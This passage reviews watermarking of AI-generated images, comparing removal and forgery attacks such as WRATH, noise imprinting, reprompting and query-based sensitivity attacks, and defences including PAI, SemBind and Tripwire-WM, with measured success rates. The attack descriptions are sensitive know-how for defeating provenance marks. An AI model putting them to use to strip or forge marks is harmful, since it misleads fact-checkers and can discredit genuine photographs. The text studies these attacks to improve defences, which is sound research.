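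The edits that a mark survives can also reveal which features of the image contain it. *WRATH*, by Jiang, Hu and colleagues, bases an attack on this idea. If blurring destroys a mark but changing the brightness doesn't, the mark is probably in features that blurring alters and a brightness change doesn't. The paper calls these features carriers.

The attacker edits copies of one marked image and asks the provider's detector about each copy, needing only a yes or no answer, to learn which edits the watermark survives. Fewer than 100 queries, covering 12 types of edit, were enough for every watermark tested. The attacker also collects 1,000 marked images, which cost about $14.40 to generate with Amazon's Titan model, and trains a neural network on them to pick out features that stay the same under edits the watermark survives and change under edits that destroy it. The attacker trains the network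 once per watermark and can then use it on any number of images.

An attacker removes a mark by altering the picture until the network's reading of the carriers is far from the original, and forges one by moving an unmarked picture's reading towards the average for marked pictures. For marks that change a picture's structure, such as Tree-Ring, forgery works better when another network redraws the picture with the carriers in place.

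The team attacked Amazon's deployed mark and six academic ones. Removal succeeded on more than half the images for all seven, and on 95% for Amazon's, with little visible change, though it could leave visible flaws in images marked with StegaStamp or Gaussian Shading. Ordinary redrawing removed Amazon's mark from every image but changed the images more. The forgery results, averaged over unmarked images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, varied much more than the removal results.

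| Watermark | Reported as marked before the attack | Reported as marked after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan | 3.5% | 14% |
| DWT-DCT | 11% | 79.5% |
| HiDDeN | 0% | 28.8% |
| Stable Signature | 21.5% | 84.3% |
| StegaStamp | 2.8% | 72.5% |
| Tree-Ring | 1.3% | 45.5% |
| Gaussian Shading | 1% | 99.8% |

The paper's headline forgery success rate of up to 100% comes from academic watermarks. On Amazon's watermark, the only deployed system tested, forgery succeeded on 7% to 22% of images, depending on their source. All the target images were AI-generated, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on photographs.

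The thresholds were also loose. For the academic marks, Jiang and colleagues chose thresholds where missed marks and false alarms were about equally common, and the Stable Signature detector then flagged up to 25% of images that nobody had attacked. They defend this choice by noting that limiting false alarms to 1% would make the detector miss 19% of marked images. But a provider that wanted to avoid accusing photographers would set a stricter threshold, and some of these forgeries would fail.

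Jiang and colleagues conclude that robustness exposes the mark, but their comparisons suggest that it plays a smaller part. Their network told marked images from unmarked ones with 83.1% accuracy, averaged over the six academic marks. A classifier that used only information about which edits destroy the mark reached 75.8%. One trained on marked images and unmarked pictures from elsewhere reached 80.5% without querying the detector. Information about which edits a mark survives therefore improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The method also relies on comparing edits that leave the mark intact with edits that destroy it, which would be impossible for a mark that survived every edit on the list.

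The attack depends most on the marks using the same carriers in every image. For DWT-DCT, HiDDeN and StegaStamp, the frequencies that carry the mark in two different images overlapped by 0.52 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For RivaGAN, whose encoder places the mark to suit each image, the overlap was 0.21, and the attack appeared not to work. Changing the embedded message didn't protect the other marks, because the underlying pattern stayed nearly the same.

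Varying the key helped. When the provider spread 100 Gaussian Shading images over more than 20 keys, the network did no better than guessing. Undetectable marks such as PRC aim for the same protection with a single key, but in the team's tests, shifting an image by a few pixels often removed such cryptographic marks. The current marks that hide their pattern best can therefore be very easy to remove, and Jiang and colleagues call combining secrecy with robustness an open problem.

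### Whether training for robustness helps forgers

*Robust Watermarks Leak* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct reason to expect a trade-off. To help a mark survive damage, an encoder spreads it over more of the picture or makes it stronger. This redundancy helps the detector, but it also helps anyone else looking for a pattern.

One attack puts a single marked image through a standard image-recognition network, finds the few internal features that seem to respond to the mark, and computes a change that disrupts them. The attacker can apply that change to the marked image to remove the mark, or apply it in reverse to another picture to forge the mark. On StegaStamp, removal and forgery both succeeded every time. Removal succeeded on 87% of images for PIMoG, 78% for CIN and 77% for HiDDeN, and forgery succeeded on 91% to 100% for these three. The attack always removed RivaGAN's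 mark but forged it only 18% of the time.

Ba's team aimed for a threshold that one unmarked image in 20 would pass by chance, which inflates the forgery rates. For StegaStamp, the threshold was 57% of bits matching, which nearly one unmarked image in ten would reach on a 100-bit mark. The comparison across marks is still informative. One leak exposed StegaStamp to both forgery and removal, whereas its perfect forgery rate should have come with a low removal rate if resisting removal made forgery easier. Similarly, the preference model of Souček's team could both forge and remove VideoSeal.

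These results show that robust marks leak, but not whether less robust versions of the same marks would leak less. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* by training StegaStamp and HiDDeN with and without simulated edits. They estimated each 100-bit mark by averaging over 30 images that carried the same message, then added the estimate to clean pictures. The table shows the share of message bits that the detector then read correctly. The last column shows the results when training also included a penalty meant to keep the message out of the difference between a marked picture and its original.

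| Watermark and pictures | Trained without edits | Trained with edits | With edits and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, everyday scenes | 66.5% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| StegaStamp, faces | 84.8% | 100% | 95.0% |
| HiDDeN, everyday scenes | 54.5% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| HiDDeN, faces | 57.5% | 58.8% | 58.4% |

Training StegaStamp to resist removal makes it much easier to forge. At a threshold of 75 matches, an average forgery on everyday scenes would fail against the version trained without edits but pass easily against the robust one. A forger's copy of a mark resembles a badly damaged original, so a decoder that has learned to read damaged marks will also read an imperfect forgery.

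HiDDeN hardly changed, though it isn't clear that its design is the reason. Without robustness training, its decoder read only 83% to 89% of the bits correctly in untouched marked images, and a weak decoder also reads forgeries badly. When the forger estimated the watermark from a single image, robustness training did raise the share of bits that HiDDeN's decoder read correctly from forgeries, from 53% to 63% on everyday scenes and from 55% to 69% on faces.

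Marks that resist removal may be easier to forge partly because they are stronger. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that changes below a certain size can't alter the verdict. On everyday scenes, the ordinary StegaStamp mark changed pixel values by about 7 levels out of 255, while the certified version trained with the most noise changed them by about 26. A stronger mark is easier to copy whether or not the decoder is more tolerant. But strength can't explain everything, because one certified version for faces altered the pictures less than the ordinary mark did, by about 5.5 levels instead of 7, and the share of bits forged still rose from 85% to 94%.

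The penalty weakens the link between robustness and leakage but doesn't remove it. It kept the certified robustness and lowered the share of watermark bits that forgeries got right in every reported pairing, in one case from 81% to 71%. For StegaStamp, though, most of the robust versions still leaked far more than the version trained without edits, and forgeries with 95% of the bits right would pass any realistic detection threshold.

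### Marks tested against both attacks

If the trade-off always held, marks that resist removal should be easy to forge, and marks that resist forgery should be easy to remove. Liu and colleagues tested five marks against both attacks and report a clear trade-off among the existing ones. The table shows how often the detector was right about ownership, which means finding the owner's mark after a removal attack and deciding that the picture isn't the owner's after a forgery attack.

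| Watermark | Right after removal attacks | Right after forgery attacks | Forgery attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 44.0% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.9% | 15.8% | 3 |
| Tree-Ring | 53.0% | 89.2% | 3 |
| EditGuard | 50.2% | 37.1% | 1 |
| PAI | 99.0% | 96.3% | 3 |

Stable Signature, which comes from a retrained part of the generator, and Gaussian Shading look like opposites, and Tree-Ring fits the pattern loosely. EditGuard is weak against both removal and forgery, and PAI is strong against both, so at most three of the five marks support a trade-off. There are also large differences between removal methods behind the averages. Purification removed nearly all the Stable Signature and EditGuard marks, while changes calculated with a substitute classifier removed few or none of them. Tree-Ring survived purification in 67% of images but survived the calculated changes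 in only 6%.

Even the two clear opposites may partly reflect the choice of attacks. Stable Signature was tested against only one forgery attack, which tried to extract the mark's pattern. Another attack, WRATH, forged it on 84% of images on average, though with a loose threshold, and removed Gaussian Shading from more than half of images. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the imprinting attack from Müller's team forged Tree-Ring only 1% of the time and never removed Gaussian Shading, but Müller's team had used it to forge Tree-Ring on nearly every photograph when the forger's and provider's models were similar.

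Many marks may also be removable but hard to forge simply because a forger has to know more about the mark than a remover does. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* reports that forgery was much harder than removal for the marks it tested, and failed except in some cases where the attacker knew the internals of the system. This pattern will tend to appear even if robustness has no effect on forgery.

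Liu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to detectors that produce a single score, so the provider can only adjust a threshold. That doesn't explain the difference between Stable Signature and Gaussian Shading, which are separate designs rather than one design with two thresholds. A single score can also be enough if forgeries score well below genuine marks that have been through ordinary edits.

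Their alternative, PAI, ties the mark to a user's private key in two steps. The provider first computes the starting noise from the key *K* and a number *S* derived from the time of generation:

*x* = √(−2 ln *S*) · cos(2π · Φ(*K*))

Φ converts the key's normally distributed values into values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the formula combines these with *S* to produce noise that looks ordinary. During the first few steps of denoising, the provider multiplies the model's prediction of the finished picture by *γK* + 1, where *γ* is a small constant. This shifts the picture slightly in a direction that depends on the key, which is the "semantic deflection" in the paper's title.

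To check a picture, the provider undoes both steps with the owner's key and subtracts the expected noise from the noise it recovers. With the right key, the difference is small. The detector reduces the difference to a point on a two-dimensional map, which reflects its direction as well as its size. In the team's tests, removal and forgery attacks that produced differences of similar size moved the point in opposite directions, so the detector could distinguish attacks that it would have confused using size alone.

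The team proves that, with an ideal generator, a wrong key always gives a larger difference than the right one. This rules out forging with a made-up key, but a forger who copies the starting noise from a victim's picture doesn't need a key, because the provider will check the forgery with the victim's real one. The evidence that PAI resists such copying comes from experiments, in which its detector rejected 97% of reprompted pictures and all the imprinted ones. PAI's scores are all whole percentages, while most of the other methods' scores aren't, which suggests that the team tested PAI on far fewer images. Attackers who knew the generator couldn't recover the key, and those who knew the two-dimensional map couldn't use it to change the verdict on ownership.

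PAI suits a copyright dispute, where the owner supplies a key. A public checker given a picture from an unknown source would need the provider to try every user's key, and each extra key adds another chance of a false alarm. PAI shows that one mark can do well against a fixed set of removal and forgery attacks, but it relies on a key that a checker for "AI-made" pictures usually lacks.

A provider can sometimes make forgery harder without changing the mark. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes choosing one of several keys at random for each output and accepting an image's mark only if exactly one key matches. A forger who learns from many images picks up a mixture of keys. With four keys, the success rate for forging Tree-Ring marks fell from 100% to 2% in a preliminary study. The embedding stays the same, so the mark should be about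 as hard to remove as before. The method protects less against a forger who copies the noise from a single image, because that copy contains only one key.

### What the mathematics allows

Proofs about codes also count against a general law that resisting removal makes forgery easier. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025 paper) treats a mark as a string of symbols and examines when a detector can reject unrelated strings while still accepting marked strings that have been damaged. For strings of bits, a detector can't do both once an attacker may change more than half of them. An attacker who replaces every bit with a random one changes about half and leaves nothing of the original, so a detector that accepted the result would also have to accept unmarked strings.

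Below that limit, a code can resist both removal and forgery. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) constructs codes whose output looks random without the key and which stay robust when the attacker can query the detector. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) states the guarantee for any error rate below one quarter, assuming that a well-studied problem called learning parity with noise is hard. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) explains that the attacker may query both the encoder and the decoder, and that however the attacker uses these queries, the code behaves like an ideal system that records every string it issues and accepts a new string only if it is close enough to a recorded one. In a 100-bit mark, an error rate just below a quarter would mean a threshold of about 75 matching bits, although the proofs concern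 much longer strings.

The guarantee applies to the bits that the detector recovers, not to the picture itself. Shifting a picture by a few pixels may scramble far more than a quarter of those bits, which would explain why marks built on such codes are so fragile in practice. The guarantee also permits copying. A forger who copies the starting noise of a marked picture onto a photograph produces a string close to one that the provider issued, and even the ideal system would accept it, because its list records which strings the provider issued but not which pictures they belong to.

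## Marks tied to what the image shows

A detector can expose a copied mark only if the mark is tied to its original picture. Content binding creates this tie by making the mark depend on what the image shows. The provider summarises the picture in a short code and builds that code into the mark. To check an image, the detector computes a new code from it and rejects the mark if the two codes don't match.

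The signature-based remedy of 2003 also tied a mark to its picture, but its detector needed the unmarked original. A public checker has only the submitted image, which somebody may have compressed or resized. The code that ties the mark to the image therefore has to survive compression and resizing but still change when the subject does. An ordinary cryptographic hash won't work, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.

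### How much difference to tolerate

A neural network can learn to produce such a code, known as a semantic hash. In *SemBind*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1,024 output bits on images from about 96,000 prompts. They generated 16 images per prompt and made an edited copy of each. Training made the codes for each prompt's 32 images more alike and pushed the codes for different prompts towards differing in 512 bits, the average for unrelated codes. The table shows how many bits differed on average in their tests. MS-COCO is a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and people wrote the other prompts for Stable Diffusion.

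| Images compared | MS-COCO captions | Stable Diffusion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| An image and an edited copy | 23 | 36 |
| Two images from the same prompt | 73 | 103 |
| Images from different prompts | 509 | 429 |
| The closest image from a different prompt | 319 | 238 |

The gap is narrower for the Stable Diffusion prompts, which supplied only 12% of the training images.

A detector that tolerates many differing bits will accept a mark copied onto a picture with similar content, while one that tolerates few will reject genuine images after heavy processing. *Reject and Report* measured this tradeoff with SEAL, an older content-bound mark that divides the starting noise into patches. SEAL's detector counts how many patches match the picture. When it required 12 matches, it accepted 7.6% of reprompted forgeries (new pictures generated from copied noise) and 1% of imprinted ones (existing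 photographs altered to carry copied noise), but only 72% of genuine images after ordinary edits. When it required five, it accepted 86% of the edited genuine images, 44% of the reprompted forgeries and 32% of the imprinted ones.

A better hash can reduce both kinds of error, because it widens the gap between an edited copy and a different picture.

### SynthID's content-dependent marks

Google trains SynthID's encoder to make marks that depend on each image's content. Gowal and colleagues describe training penalties that make a mark taken from one image less likely to work on another. If the training succeeds, a pattern averaged from plain black images, like the one the developer Aloshdenny described, should fail on a photograph.

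Varying the mark from picture to picture isn't enough to prevent copying. VideoSeal's marks vary too, and its decoder still accepted them on other photographs in Souček and colleagues' tests. Google's training penalties rightly target the transfer itself, but the main text of the SynthID paper doesn't report how often a transplanted mark passes, with or without them. Its experiments cover image quality, everyday edits and reading the payload. The training is a reason to expect some resistance to copying, but nobody outside Google can say how much.

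Gowal and colleagues note that preventing such transfers may reduce image quality. They add that a provider can update its decoder at any time but can't change the marks on images already in circulation. If a SynthID encoder's marks prove easy to transfer, a better encoder will protect only later images.

A second proposed safeguard is for the provider to store a compact numerical description of every image it generates. To pass the check, an image would then need both the right payload and a match in the database. This works with any mark, including one that doesn't depend on the image's content. But storage costs money, and chance matches become more common as the database grows, so a provider might have to delete old entries. The images those entries described would then fail the check.

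### Marks that look like random noise

SemBind and its successor Tripwire-WM build on undetectable marks, mainly PRC, whose pattern nobody can see without the key. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, constructed the kind of code that PRC uses. The key is a long list of parity checks, each a small set of positions in a string of bits. In a marked string without errors, every set contains an even number of ones. The encoder produces such a string and then disguises it:

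*x* = *Gs* + *e* + *z*

The additions work on bits, so 1 + 1 = 0. *G* is a table whose columns all satisfy the secret checks, and *s* is a fresh random string that selects which columns to combine. The encoder then adds a few random errors, *e*, and a fixed random string, *z*. In the image version, the resulting bits set the sign of each number in the initial latent.

The detector recovers the signs by inversion, removes *z* and counts how many checks hold. If each check covers *t* positions and a share *q* of the bits is wrong, a check holds with probability

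[1 + (1 − 2*q*)ᵗ] / 2

Suppose a detector runs 10,000 checks of three positions each. About 50% hold by chance in an unmarked picture, and about 76% hold in a marked one with 10% of its bits wrong. Christ and Gunn's decoding rule sets the threshold at 60%, so the detector finds the mark as long as fewer than about 21% of the bits are wrong.

Averaging fails against this mark because *s* is new for every image. Each position is positive about as often as negative, so the average of many latents tends to zero everywhere. Averaging can recover the fixed pattern that Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading reuse by default. To see any structure in PRC, an attacker must combine the signs at the positions of one check, and a latent of 16,384 numbers contains about 730 billion possible sets of three positions.

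A computer can search that many sets, so short checks are unsafe. Using seven positions per check makes the search far larger, but in the same example the detector loses the mark once about 10% of the bits are wrong, instead of 21%. Hiding this kind of mark better therefore makes it easier to remove. This conflict between secrecy and robustness exists whether or not anyone attempts a forgery.

The proof of undetectability relies mainly on the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone receives many sums of randomly chosen bits of a secret string, with some of the answers flipped, and must distinguish them from random answers. School algebra would recover the secret if no answers were flipped, but the flips introduce errors that multiply during the calculation, and cryptographers assume that no efficient method exists. The construction also relies on the assumption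 that nobody can work out the secret checks from *G*, which is public in the public-key version.

These assumptions protect only codes that are long enough, and the ones in use may be too short. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found attacks that work at practical sizes. Recovering part of the key to the image mark took fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations (about 70 trillion), while cryptographers usually want an attack to require 2¹²⁸. In the easiest case, about four million operations were enough to detect a mark. Another attack removes the mark by working out which errors the encoder added, then adding more until there are too many for the decoder to correct.

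The key-recovery attack starts from the published *G*, but a company that marks only its own images can keep *G* secret. Wang and colleagues also propose safer parameters and a better way to generate keys. They think image marks of this kind can remain practical, though with weaker guarantees of undetectability.

The cryptographic discoveries of autumn 2026 might affect the assumption itself. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency (Anthropic, 2026). The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the statement names no affected algorithm and that the companies won't publish their methods.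 Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the findings affect learning parity with noise, even with the assurance about NIST's standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and a shortened version of the AES cipher, not on learning parity with noise.

A break would let attackers recognise marked images and perhaps learn the mark from many examples. It would make little difference to a forger who copies the starting noise of one image, because copying it requires no key.

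### SemBind

SemBind, published in January 2026, ties the starting noise to the picture by flipping the signs of some of the noise values. The provider generates an auxiliary image from the user's prompt and computes that image's 1,024-bit code. It repeats the code to cover a chosen share of the latent, called the mask ratio, and shuffles the result with a secret key. Wherever the shuffled code has a 1, the provider flips the sign of the marked noise. It then generates the user's image from the resulting noise.

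To check a picture, the detector computes a code from it, uses the code to rebuild the flips, and undoes them in the recovered noise. It then looks for the underlying mark. Most of the flips cancel because the auxiliary image and the released one come from the same prompt. If a forger has moved the noise to an image of another subject, many of the flips remain.

The mask ratio determines how much damage a wrong subject causes. The figures here assume that the detector recovers the noise perfectly. On the MS-COCO captions, the codes of unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits, so with the whole latent covered, half of the signs are wrong and nothing of the mark remains. With half the latent covered, only a quarter are wrong. Genuine images are also affected, because their codes differ from those of their auxiliary images in about 7% of bits. This adds about 7% wrong signs at full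 coverage and 3.6% at half.

Zhang and colleagues used full coverage for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. They used half coverage for PRC and Gaussian Shading++, a later version of Gaussian Shading that is also undetectable, presumably because those decoders tolerate fewer errors. The table gives their results when the forger used the provider's own model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 100 images per test. Without SemBind, the detectors accepted every imprinted photograph and 84% to 100% of the reprompted pictures. The last column averages results across six kinds of edit to genuine images from the Stable Diffusion prompts.

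| Mark with SemBind | Imprinted forgeries accepted (MS-COCO / Stable Diffusion prompts) | Reprompted forgeries accepted (same order) | Genuine images found after edits, without and with SemBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 8% / 2% | 14% / 54% | 99.7% / 99.2% |
| Gaussian Shading | 10% / 7% | 6% / 60% | 99.8% / 99.3% |
| PRC | 27% / 25% | 50% / 51% | 99.5% / 94.0% |
| Gaussian Shading++ | 59% / 49% | 25% / 43% | 97.3% / 93.2% |

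The more robust marks, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, gained the most protection against imprinting and lost almost no robustness. They had spare error tolerance, which let SemBind use a stronger binding. PRC had less spare tolerance, so SemBind gave it a weaker binding, but it still lost more robustness than the other two.

SemBind also preserves undetectability. Normally distributed noise is symmetric around zero, so flipping signs in a pattern that doesn't depend on the noise leaves its distribution unchanged.

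The defence requires the provider to keep the hashing network secret. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks from the same data and instructions, changing only the random starting point, and their codes for the same image differed in about half the bits. A forger who repeats the training therefore can't calculate the provider's code. But a forger can succeed without knowing the code if the forged picture produces one close to the source image's. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues pasted a picture of a cat over other images, and the codes moved steadily closer to the cat picture's code as the pasted area grew.

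### Tripwire-WM

When SemBind rejects a forgery, the mark seems to be absent, as in any ordinary photograph, so the provider doesn't learn that somebody tried to copy it. *Reject and Report* (November 2026) introduced Tripwire-WM to detect the attempt as well as reject it.

Each number in the initial latent has a sign and a magnitude, and PRC uses only the signs. Tripwire-WM leaves PRC's signs unchanged and writes the content code into the magnitudes. A forger who copies the noise copies both, so the forged picture contains a valid PRC mark but a content code that describes a different image.

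The provider must write the code into the noise before the image exists, but the code depends on the image, which depends on the noise. Tripwire-WM solves this circular problem by generating a draft image first. The signs carry a serial number that the provider never reuses with the same key. From that number and the key, the provider computes a full set of provisional magnitudes, generates the draft from them and summarises it in a 128-bit code. It then writes the code into the magnitudes, keeps the signs, and generates the final image from the same prompt. The final image differs from the draft, but the hashing network has been trained to give similar codes to images from the same prompt.

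To write a 0, the provider leaves a magnitude as it is. To write a 1, it swaps the magnitude for its mirror image in the distribution:

Flip(*a*) = *F*⁻¹(1 − *F*(*a*))

*F*(*a*) is the share of magnitudes smaller than *a*. A magnitude of 0.2 is larger than about 16% of the others, so it becomes 1.41, which is larger than about 84%. Applying the same rule to 1.41 gives 0.2. The rule swaps small and large magnitudes but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. The provider also scrambles the bits with a secret random string before writing them, so that they don't depend on the provisional magnitudes. The final noise is then as hard to distinguish from ordinary noise as PRC's noise is.

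Inversion recovers magnitudes much less accurately than signs. Tripwire-WM therefore adds 24 checking bits to the code and spreads the resulting 152 bits over all 16,384 magnitudes, using more than 100 for each bit. The decoder almost always either recovers the whole code exactly or reports failure. By the paper's estimate, it returns a wrong code less than once in two million attempts.

The detector then compares the recovered code with the one it computes from the picture, giving more weight to stable bits. If a bit changes between draft and final image with probability *p*, a match adds ln(2(1 − *p*)) to the score and a mismatch adds ln(2*p*), which is negative. A bit that changes 5% of the time adds 0.64 for a match and −2.30 for a mismatch, compared with 0.34 and −0.51 for a bit that changes 30% of the time. The threshold in the main tests was meant to accept 99.5% of unedited genuine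 images, and during calibration 1.4% of unrelated pairs also passed it.

If the code is unreadable, the detector can't determine which of two values, such as 0.2 or 1.41, a particular magnitude had. It can still compute the average of the two from the serial number and key, then check whether the recovered magnitudes rise and fall with these averages. On a genuine image they do, even after heavy processing, but they don't if a forger has replaced them. The combinations of check results lead to four verdicts.

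| Mark in the signs | Code in the magnitudes | Verdict | Image accepted | Provider alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Not checked | Unwatermarked | No | No |
| Present | Fits the picture | Watermarked | Yes | No |
| Present | Doesn't fit the picture | Forged | No | Yes |
| Present | Unreadable, but the magnitudes follow the expected averages | Unverified | No | No |
| Present | Unreadable, and the magnitudes don't follow the averages | Forged | No | Yes |

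An alert includes the serial number, so the provider can also find out which of its images the forger copied.

### How many forgeries get through

In the main experiments, the provider and the forger both used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is the forger's best case. The table shows the share of forgeries that the detector accepted. Each reprompting figure is based on 1,000 pictures and each imprinting figure on 100 photographs.

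| Forgery and source prompts | Underlying mark | No defence | SemBind | Tripwire-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprinted, MS-COCO | PRC | 99.0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Imprinted, MS-COCO | Gaussian Shading++ | 100% | 55.0% | 0% |
| Imprinted, Stable Diffusion prompts | PRC | 100% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Imprinted, Stable Diffusion prompts | Gaussian Shading++ | 100% | 43.0% | 0% |
| Reprompted, MS-COCO | PRC | 95.6% | 16.9% | 1.4% |
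| Reprompted, MS-COCO | Gaussian Shading++ | 96.9% | 46.2% | 1.8% |
| Reprompted, Stable Diffusion prompts | PRC | 92.2% | 38.2% | 13.4% |
| Reprompted, Stable Diffusion prompts | Gaussian Shading++ | 94.7% | 61.4% | 11.3% |

When the forger used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead, Tripwire-WM again accepted none of the imprinted photographs. Each test used 100 photographs, so these results are compatible with a true forgery rate of up to about 3% in any one setting. Tripwire-WM accepted 99.0% to 99.6% of unedited genuine images, so its low forgery rates didn't come from rejecting nearly everything.

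It also reported at least 98% of the imprinted forgeries to the provider, and 78% to 94% of the reprompted ones made with the provider's model. It raised false alerts on at most 1% of unedited genuine images. In a smaller test with Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, it accepted at most 2.4% of either kind of forgery.

Reprompting succeeded far more often with the Stable Diffusion prompts than with those from MS-COCO, the source of about 90% of the hashing network's training prompts. Forgeries were also accepted more often when their new prompt was similar to the source image's prompt. With the Stable Diffusion prompts, acceptance was 4% for the tenth of forgeries with the least similar prompts and 24% to 27% for the tenth with the most similar.

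A forger can exploit this by choosing a source image that resembles the target. To discredit a news photograph, for example, they could describe it to the provider's generator, obtain a marked image of much the same scene, and imprint that image's noise onto the photograph. The hash distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, and by the paper's own account, a forgery showing the same scene with a different individual passes. A face swap in a genuine marked image would probably pass for the same reason. The imprinting tests paired each marked image with a different MS-COCO photograph and didn't measure what happens when the two are deliberately alike, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence about a forger who chooses a similar image.

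Content binding doesn't help when a user uploads a real photograph to an AI editor for a small change and the editor marks it, because the mark matches the picture. The Tripwire-WM tests exclude this case through the assumption that the service takes only written prompts.

Other defences did worse in the same experiments. Lee and colleagues look for the distortion that a forger's model leaves in the noise, which requires no change to the mark. Their check for overall drift flagged about 96% to 98% of blurred genuine images, because blur distorts the noise too. Their check for local distortion raised few false alarms but caught at most 29% of the reprompted forgeries. PAI, the semantic-deflection mark whose developers reported strong resistance to copying, accepted 88.5% of reprompted forgeries and every imprinted one. Because the two teams' results for PAI differ so much, its apparent success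 against both removal and forgery needs independent confirmation.

### Surviving edits and removal

Tripwire-WM cannot be more robust than the mark underneath it, because the detector reads the content code only after finding that mark. The next table shows the share of genuine images that the PRC version accepted after each change, first for MS-COCO and then for the Stable Diffusion prompts.

| Change to the image | PRC alone | With SemBind | With Tripwire-WM |
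|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 96.9% / 94.0% | 94.1% / 87.1% | 96.1% / 94.0% |
| Blur | 91.0% / 84.1% | 79.3% / 60.2% | 93.3% / 88.2% |
| Light diffusion redraw | 90.9% / 87.6% | 82.9% / 74.3% | 91.4% / 91.3% |
| Compression and rebuilding by a neural network | 88.7% / 85.9% | 85.0% / 72.4% | 88.8% / 85.5% |

SemBind damages the signs that PRC relies on, while Tripwire-WM leaves them intact. Some Tripwire-WM figures exceed those for PRC alone, probably by chance, because an extra check on the same images could only reject more of them. Across all edits and both underlying marks, Tripwire-WM never fell more than 3.1 percentage points below the undefended mark, and it raised false alerts on at most 1% of edited genuine images.

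Here, resistance to forgery improved with almost no loss of resistance to removal. But the redraws were light, and a heavier attack that destroys the signs would defeat both Tripwire-WM and PRC. The detector would then return "unwatermarked" and the provider would receive no alert.

Generating the draft doubles the time per image, from about three seconds to six on a data-centre processor. Checking an image takes about 21 seconds, nearly all for inversion, so one processor could check roughly 4,000 images a day. The serial number has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion images per key. At the rate Google and its partners were adding SynthID marks in 2026, a key would run out in less than nine days.

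### Forgers who know the design

A forger who understands Tripwire-WM might keep the copied signs, which carry the mark, and replace the magnitudes to make the code unreadable. The detector still rejects such a picture, but the forger hopes to avoid the alert. *Reject and Report* tried several ways of doing this. Without the check on the averages, up to 95% of these forgeries were judged "unverified", which triggers no alert. With the check, at most 2.4% were, except when the forger swapped half of the magnitudes for their mirror images, which leaves the averages unchanged. In that case, 13.6% were judged unverified.

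More forgeries escaped notice when the forger redrew all the magnitudes and also flipped a fifth of the signs. About a third of the pictures then lost the mark altogether and so raised no alert. These methods can hide an attempt from the provider, but none of them got a forgery accepted more often than ordinary reprompting, which succeeded 1.8% of the time.

Attacking the hashing network is more dangerous. The network takes as input the output of three publicly available image-recognition models. A forger can make small changes to a picture so that one of these models produces similar output for it and the source image. The detector accepted up to 9.2% of forgeries when the forger correctly guessed one of the three models, and at most 1.4% when the guess was wrong. The rate rose to 60% when the forger attacked all three at once, and to 83% when the forger used the hashing network itself,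 although no colour value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

The network must therefore stay as secret as a key, but it lacks a key's mathematical protection. A provider could make the network harder to guess by choosing other recognition models or training its own. *Reject and Report* also tested an extra check that lightly redraws the picture and compares its code before and after. This check stopped all the calculated attacks, but the tests didn't include a forger who designs the changes to survive the redraw.

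All these results come from openly available Stable Diffusion models, not from a commercial service. They also assume that the forger cannot submit images to the detector, but a public checker would allow this.

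## Who may use the detector, and what its answers reveal

A fact-checker can ask the detector whether a picture carries a mark, and an attacker can send the same request to find out whether an altered picture still does. Tripwire-WM's tests assumed a closed detector and so did not include attackers' requests, but anyone can query a public detector.

Even a few answers from a public detector help attackers. Someone whose removal attack works only part of the time can check a fake before posting it, and try another attack if the mark is still there. A forger can likewise make several attempts and keep one that passes.

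### Learning a mark from yes-or-no answers

With enough answers from the detector, an attacker can learn the mark. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described this sensitivity attack in 1997, when engineers expected to build watermark detectors into consumer devices for copy protection.

In the spread-spectrum example, the mark adds +1 or −1 to each of 10,000 coefficients, and the detector reports a mark when the correlation exceeds 0.5. The attacker degrades a marked image until the detector only just finds the mark, so that a small change can alter the answer. The attacker then raises one coefficient slightly. If the mark's value there is +1, the correlation rises and the detector still finds the mark. If the value is −1, the correlation drops below 0.5 and the answer changes. The image's own variation doesn't interfere, because the rest of the image stays the same between queries.

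Each answer reveals one value of the secret sequence, and the attacker then moves on to the next coefficient. The attacker uses the degraded picture only for measurement. Once the attacker knows the sequence, they can subtract it from an undegraded copy of a marked image to remove the watermark, or add it to an authentic photograph to forge one.

*Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images* (Linnartz and van Dijk, 1998) estimates that a detector leaks up to one bit of information per query. A sequence of 10,000 random signs contains 10,000 bits, so learning all of it takes at least 10,000 yes-or-no answers, a modest number for a computer. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (El Choubassi and Moulin, 2005) gives an algorithm that needs at most *n* + 1 operations for a signal of *n* numbers, so the work grows only in proportion to the signal's length.

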